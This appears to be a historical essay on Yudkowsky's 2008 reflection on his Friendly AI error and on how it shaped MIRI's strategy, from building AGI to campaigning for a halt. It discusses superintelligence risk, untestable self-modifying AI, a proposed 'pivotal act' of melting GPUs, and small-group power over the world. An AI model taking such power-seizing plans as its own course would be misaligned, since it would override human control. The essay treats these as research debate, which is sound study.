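A commenter called Yvain asked how much safety research is enough. He argued that even an AI Yudkowsky coded immediately would be more likely to be Friendly than one from a competitor who had never considered the matter, so Yudkowsky should continue research only until the last moment when he was confident of winning. In the invented example, if another year of research cuts the group's chance of finishing first from 20% to 10%, it must raise the chance that the group's AGI is safe from 10% to at least 19% to be worthwhile. Since Yudkowsky seemed to have no plans to stop, Yvain supposed that he must have a low opinion of his competitors.

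Yudkowsky more or less agreed. Generalizing, as he said, from one data point, he thought that in 2000 he had been about as intelligent and knowledgeable as a person could be while still charging ahead. In 2002 he was near the limit for someone aiming at a vague sort of Friendliness, and he stayed in that state for less than four months after finishing *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. (If he meant the draft of April 2002, the change came by August, a little early for "late 2002".) He concluded that beyond a certain level of ability nobody could remain "that stupid". People below that level would waste a lot of time on imprecise methods, while people above it would see the danger and slow down. He called this the last thread on which everything hung.

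One person's history is weak support for such a thread, especially when he is also the judge of his own cleverness. William_Quixote, a later commenter, added two objections. Intelligent people can have different values, and some who see the danger will go ahead because they accept more risk to others than Yudkowsky would, as William_Quixote thought oil executives do. And a person with good values may see the danger but not be free to stop, because he works inside an institution that presses him to serve its aims instead of his own.

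The leading laboratories now face this difficulty. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, and that some insiders want training to stop. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, both companies have delayed training and acknowledged the competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still rejects a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to stop, the opposite of Yudkowsky's rule. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must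 Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would rather pause immediately and seek a deal with China, and resume slowly only if that fails.

### What the old error says about his later confidence

In the comments on the 2008 essay, a reader named Cormac asked how much Yudkowsky's past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. He remarked that Yudkowsky was open about his failures but still wrote like someone who had never admitted one. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can write in a confident or doubtful style, and that people should look at what he was doing. He said the failure had "drastically affected" the standard an AI idea had to meet before he would rely on it. It had kept him from writing code so far, and had led him to spend much of his time on better theories of Friendly AI and on preparing for someone else to take over from him.

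That is a good answer about his own designs, but it is less helpful about his forecasts. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel criticized those forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 June 2022. By then Yudkowsky was saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel put the risk this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than one from anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

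His main examples were these:

- In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and expected it to destroy humanity by default.
- In 2001 he apparently expected his small team's AI to pass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power, whose AI would rewrite itself and soon transform the world.
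- By the early 2010s he put the risk of doom at around 50%, on arguments that Garfinkel thought had important gaps.

Garfinkel also anticipated the defence that Yudkowsky had already confessed his errors. He wrote that the memoirs explain why Yudkowsky took so long to fear misaligned AI, but do not address his habit of making dramatic, overconfident forecasts. This seems right about *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, where Yudkowsky regrets having trusted a superintelligence but does not mention that he had expected to build one within about a decade.

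Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked and thought there was about an even chance he would want to correct something. The debate with Hanson is also harder to judge now than it was in 2022. Progress has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, which counts against the idea of a small team building advanced AI in a basement. But the pace has alarmed people in the industry. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress, partly because of how fast AI had been advancing since that summer.

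Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that anyone who breaks new ground should be expected to have a mixed record, and that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made a large claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident and recommended allowing for that, but still taking his general view of the problem very seriously, since few people have a coherent one. Garfinkel answered that an original thinker doesn't necessarily give reliable probabilities. He said few people in their community still doubted that AI risk deserved attention, so it now mattered whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

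Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, used a funding example to show why the exact probabilities matter. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, then preventing a pandemic that would cause extinction matters in just one case out of 10,000. Shah had heard that figure attributed to Yudkowsky only second-hand. If the risk is below 50%, the same work keeps more than half its value. Ngo preferred to divide resources among several worldviews and use each to decide what to do, which makes the exact probabilities less important. Shah pointed out that the shares still matter, since cutting a worldview's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget.

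Ngo is more convincing on which ideas deserve study, and Garfinkel is more convincing on how far to trust a number. The distinction applies to the 2008 essay too. A builder doesn't have to believe any of Yudkowsky's forecasts to accept that he should understand his machine before he switches it on, as long as he thinks the danger is substantial and he can wait. But the claim that partial safety work is nearly worthless is a forecast, and whether the careful group in the race example is right to hold back depends on it.

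## How did the change shape MIRI?

Yudkowsky's change of mind redirected the institute from about 2003. Five years later, the essay explained the new course to people who had not been there. Some of them later worked for him, because his posts on Overcoming Bias became the starting material for LessWrong, a discussion site he opened in February 2009. According to Timelines, the institute called LessWrong a key venue for recruitment, and many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there.

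MIRI treats the episode as part of its history. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, linked to the essay in the January 2024 strategy update, but covered the same events only in a short account of how Yudkowsky found that he was "completely wrong" to think greater intelligence implies greater morality. Bourgon's reasons for the current strategy come from 2020 to 2023. He does recommend that MIRI drop any old belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong and move on, an attitude much like the essay's.

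### "Someone" is us

Yudkowsky still meant to build an AI, but only after solving the problem of Friendliness. In the essay, he describes his work as getting from an "incomplete map" of Friendly AI to a complete one. In April 2003, he had told the SL4 list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to write a book on rationality that would attract them.

The institute also had to declare a purpose on its tax returns. Timelines lists four versions, and building an AI appears in all but one of them:

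| Years | Declared purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007–2009 | Develop a safe, stable and self-modifying AGI, and foster a research community |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving AI, foster a research community, and otherwise improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, through research, public awareness and advice, and by building such an intelligence "as necessary" |

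In a video posted online in 2011, Yudkowsky said more bluntly that his job as a research fellow was to figure out how to build a Friendly AI and then build it. He summed up the institute's reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

The words "as necessary" were a compromise that Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director, reached with Yudkowsky while they were updating the bylaws. Muehlhauser explained in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) that he was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should attempt to build Friendly AI, and hoped it would never have to. He added that few people gave a nonprofit much chance of being first. But he feared that the world's elites would ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away, when it would be especially hard to develop the mathematics in time.

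In October 2013 the two men defended their strategy to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Yudkowsky said that civilization wasn't handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". He said the work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but any project that succeeded would need, from the start, far more concern for safety than existing AI projects had. He had never had much hope of approaching some random AGI team just before it destroyed the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe.

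The conversation also shows what he now meant by knowing that the ground was safe. Steinhardt thought Yudkowsky distrusted all statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky answered that he would happily accept a 99.999% chance of success, but did not believe statistical testing could get a superintelligence even to 90%. A test only supports predictions about cases like those tested. If 1,000 draws from a barrel all succeeded, he would put the chance of the next one failing below one in a thousand, provided it came from the same barrel. But a superintelligence would operate under conditions nobody had been able to test, and any change it made to its own code could warp it permanently.

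Steinhardt instead thought that the more technical safety work researchers do, the later builders can add safety to a project. Legg had made a similar case for partial safety work in 2008, and MIRI still did not accept it.

The institute had not always followed Yudkowsky's rule. Ben Goertzel, who argued with him in the comments on the essay, was its director of research at the time. In 2008 the institute gave a grant to help found OpenCog, Goertzel's AGI project, and eleven interns worked on it that summer with funding from Google. The institute was therefore supporting AGI programmers while Yudkowsky was explaining why he wasn't ready to write code. He did not run the institute, which had an executive director, and his rule seems to have guided his own research more than the institute's spending. The institute later lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

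### From summits to mathematics

From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly aimed to build communities concerned with threats to humanity's survival and with better reasoning. It held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky wrote the long series of posts that includes the essay. His rule partly explains this work, because if nobody knows how to build a safe AI, the first task is to find people who might work it out. He had wanted to write a book in 2003 for the same reason. But the conference also helped with publicity and fundraising, and an institute without such a rule might well have held one.

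In 2013 MIRI turned to mathematics. Singularity University had bought the Summit, and a separate group, the Center for Applied Rationality, had taken over the training in reasoning. MIRI's new programme, Agent Foundations, dealt with how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions, including decisions about itself. MIRI chose problems that it could not have solved even if they had been much simpler.

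Paul Christiano's work from this period is an example. A consistent logical system that can express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Christiano gave sentences probabilities instead of calling them true or false, which lets a system make almost accurate statements about its own beliefs. An AI that rewrites itself has to judge whether its successor will reason reliably, and to do that it must be able to reason about its own reasoning. Christiano's work was a small part of the formal theory Yudkowsky had asked for in 2008, which would describe how an AI reasons about changing itself.

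The essay's rule influenced this phase more than any other, since MIRI was trying to obtain the knowledge that Yudkowsky had said he lacked. Muehlhauser also had more practical reasons. He told Karnofsky's group that technical research attracted more capable people than strategy research did, and that academics received it better. He expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to build the systems, and not "from a philosopher's chair".

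Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI added a second research agenda, focused on machine learning, in May 2016. From 2017 MIRI's main effort went into a more engineering-heavy programme, which Nate Soares, Muehlhauser's successor, described in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. MIRI wanted new foundations for AI that would be transparent and easy to align from the beginning, as an alternative to standard machine learning. It kept most of its results secret by default, whereas in 2001 Yudkowsky had thought openness was good and secrecy was bad.

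MIRI still wanted someone to eventually build a powerful AI. In its 2017 fundraising post, it described a "minimal aligned AGI", with just enough ability to end the period in which careless projects could destroy the world. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalls discussions there about what such a machine might do. One suggestion was to melt all the GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. When she proposed using AI to make billions of dollars instead, she was told it had to be something much bigger.

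The rule explains why MIRI wanted a transparent design, since builders can't know that a system is safe if they can't see how it works. MIRI turned to engineering for a different reason. It hoped to make faster progress by trying ideas out in software.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that this research push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. They were still looking for a new plan. This is the closest MIRI has come to repeating what Yudkowsky did in 2002, when he stopped and admitted that he didn't know how to go on. In 2020 the reason was that the research wasn't working, whereas in 2002 he had seen that his plan would have killed everyone if it had worked.

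### Asking everyone to stop

MIRI began cutting back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and moved toward public awareness and governance in 2023 (MIRI, 2024). It now wants the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI named "broad public communication and policy change" as its top priority.

Bourgon gave two main reasons. The first was that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, the median guess among its researchers was that AGI was nine years away. The second was that people outside the field had proved willing to listen. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs,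 was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a forum by asking attendees for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought such policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of looked worse.

The essay's rule explains what MIRI is asking for. MIRI wants the halt to last until humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, have "drastically changed". Yudkowsky once applied this condition to his own code, and MIRI now wants governments to apply it to everyone's. In 2001 he argued that a ban would leave AI to whoever ignored it, so it makes sense that he now insists on an international agreement enforced by governments. But he had held the rule for twenty years before MIRI began to campaign for a halt. MIRI began when it did because the research had failed and the public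 was receptive.

Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, wrote in a footnote to the update that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run, and that she expected more from persuading decision-makers at the laboratories than from regulation in the next one to three years. A commenter doubted that the research had been given a fair chance. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever come up with an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions, much as physicists once spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted.

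In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a general audience. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky had already argued in the essay that being the best project is no protection, and the "anyone" in the book's title extends that point to every company and country.

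The condition about present understanding matters because MIRI does not want humanity to do without superintelligence forever, which Bourgon wrote would be "an enormous tragedy". By 2024 Yudkowsky and Soares both thought that humans shouldn't attempt alignment at all at their present level of intelligence. They preferred to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Yudkowsky had long kept this option open. In a paper published in 2008, he wrote that he had no strong confidence that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing humans, and that he might switch jobs if a better method appeared.

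MIRI did not know whether its old donors would pay for the new strategy. At the end of 2024 it expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019. When it held one (MIRI, 2025), a commenter asked why a donor who cared about effectiveness should choose MIRI over other organizations that had also changed course.

### Was the plan to build Friendly AI another mistake?

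The computer scientist Wei Dai has argued against the institute's plan since 2004, when he suggested that it put more resources into publicizing the dangers of unsafe AI and studying how to enhance human intelligence. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (December 2025), he argues that MIRI's plan of about 2013 was bad even given what people knew then. MIRI abandoned the plan because alignment proved technically hard, but Dai thinks the plan would have been a mistake even if alignment had been easy.

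His central argument is that a small team may fail to notice some safety problems, or to make them clear to others. He calls these problems "illegible", and because of them the team could never be justified in being confident enough to switch its AI on. The plan was therefore pointless if the team was cautious enough to see this and never launched, and reckless if it launched anyway.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a design has 20 hidden flaws, any of which would be fatal, and a careful team has a 90% chance of finding each one. The team would find all 20 only about 12% of the time. If an equally good second team checks the design independently, each flaw has only a 1% chance of escaping both teams, and the chance of finding all 20 rises to about 82%. But if both teams learned the subject from the same blog posts, they will probably miss some of the same flaws, and the second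 check helps less.

Dai also objected that MIRI was relying on its own controversial philosophy of ethics, and that success would have given a small group power over the whole world, which most people would have refused if asked. He thinks the plan encouraged others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote the longest reply and described it as about a quarter devil's advocacy. He accepted most of the faults on Dai's list but thought they were unavoidable, because even a large international project would have to settle questions of ethics, would overlook hidden problems and would put some people in a position to seize power. He wrote that everyone knew the plan was very bad, so Dai had to show that something else was better.

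Dai proposed instead to produce more geniuses through cloning or embryo selection, and to delay AI until they grew up. Byrnes answered that existing geniuses have done more for unsafe AI than for safe AI, so having more of them might only bring the same disaster sooner. This is a serious problem for the enhancement plan that Yudkowsky and Soares now favour, unless AI development stays halted while the children grow up.

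Byrnes also doubted that DeepMind's founders were trying to beat MIRI, because he thought they probably expected MIRI never to build anything powerful. According to an article Dai had cited, Shane Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes pointed out that Yudkowsky could have given talks and made introductions without planning to build an AI, and could have tried to build one without doing either. In 2000 Yudkowsky still wanted a superintelligence as soon as possible, so if the talk helped start the race, the plan he gave up in 2002 deserves some of the blame that Dai puts on the plan that replaced it.

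An early version of Dai's post said MIRI had planned to take over the world. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected, and Dai changed this to building a "world-altering" AI. Habryka, who had known MIRI's researchers for about a decade, remembered the plan as making technical progress, building a research field and improving the judgement of the people who would make the important decisions. Dai replied that he was writing about an earlier period, and that Yudkowsky had been the person at MIRI most eager to build something himself. The 2011 video and the dispute over the bylaws support Dai's account.

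Another commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* rejected the choice between pointless and reckless, arguing that a team can try to solve the problem without being overconfident, and "if you don't solve it you don't build it". Carl Shulman had predicted something similar in 2011, when he wrote that one of the main purposes of a small team was to have people who could actually abandon a design they couldn't show to be safe, or, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "halt, melt, and catch fire". Habryka thought that events had proved Shulman right. In his view, MIRI had done its secret research, realized that it wasn't going to work, and then done exactly this.

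MIRI's record shows that it could stop when it knew it had failed. Dai's worry is about a team that wrongly believes it has succeeded, and MIRI never came close enough to building anything for that to be tested. Yudkowsky's rule would not help such a team, because its members would think they already knew it was safe to proceed. Yudkowsky thought so himself in 2000, when he believed he had a proof.
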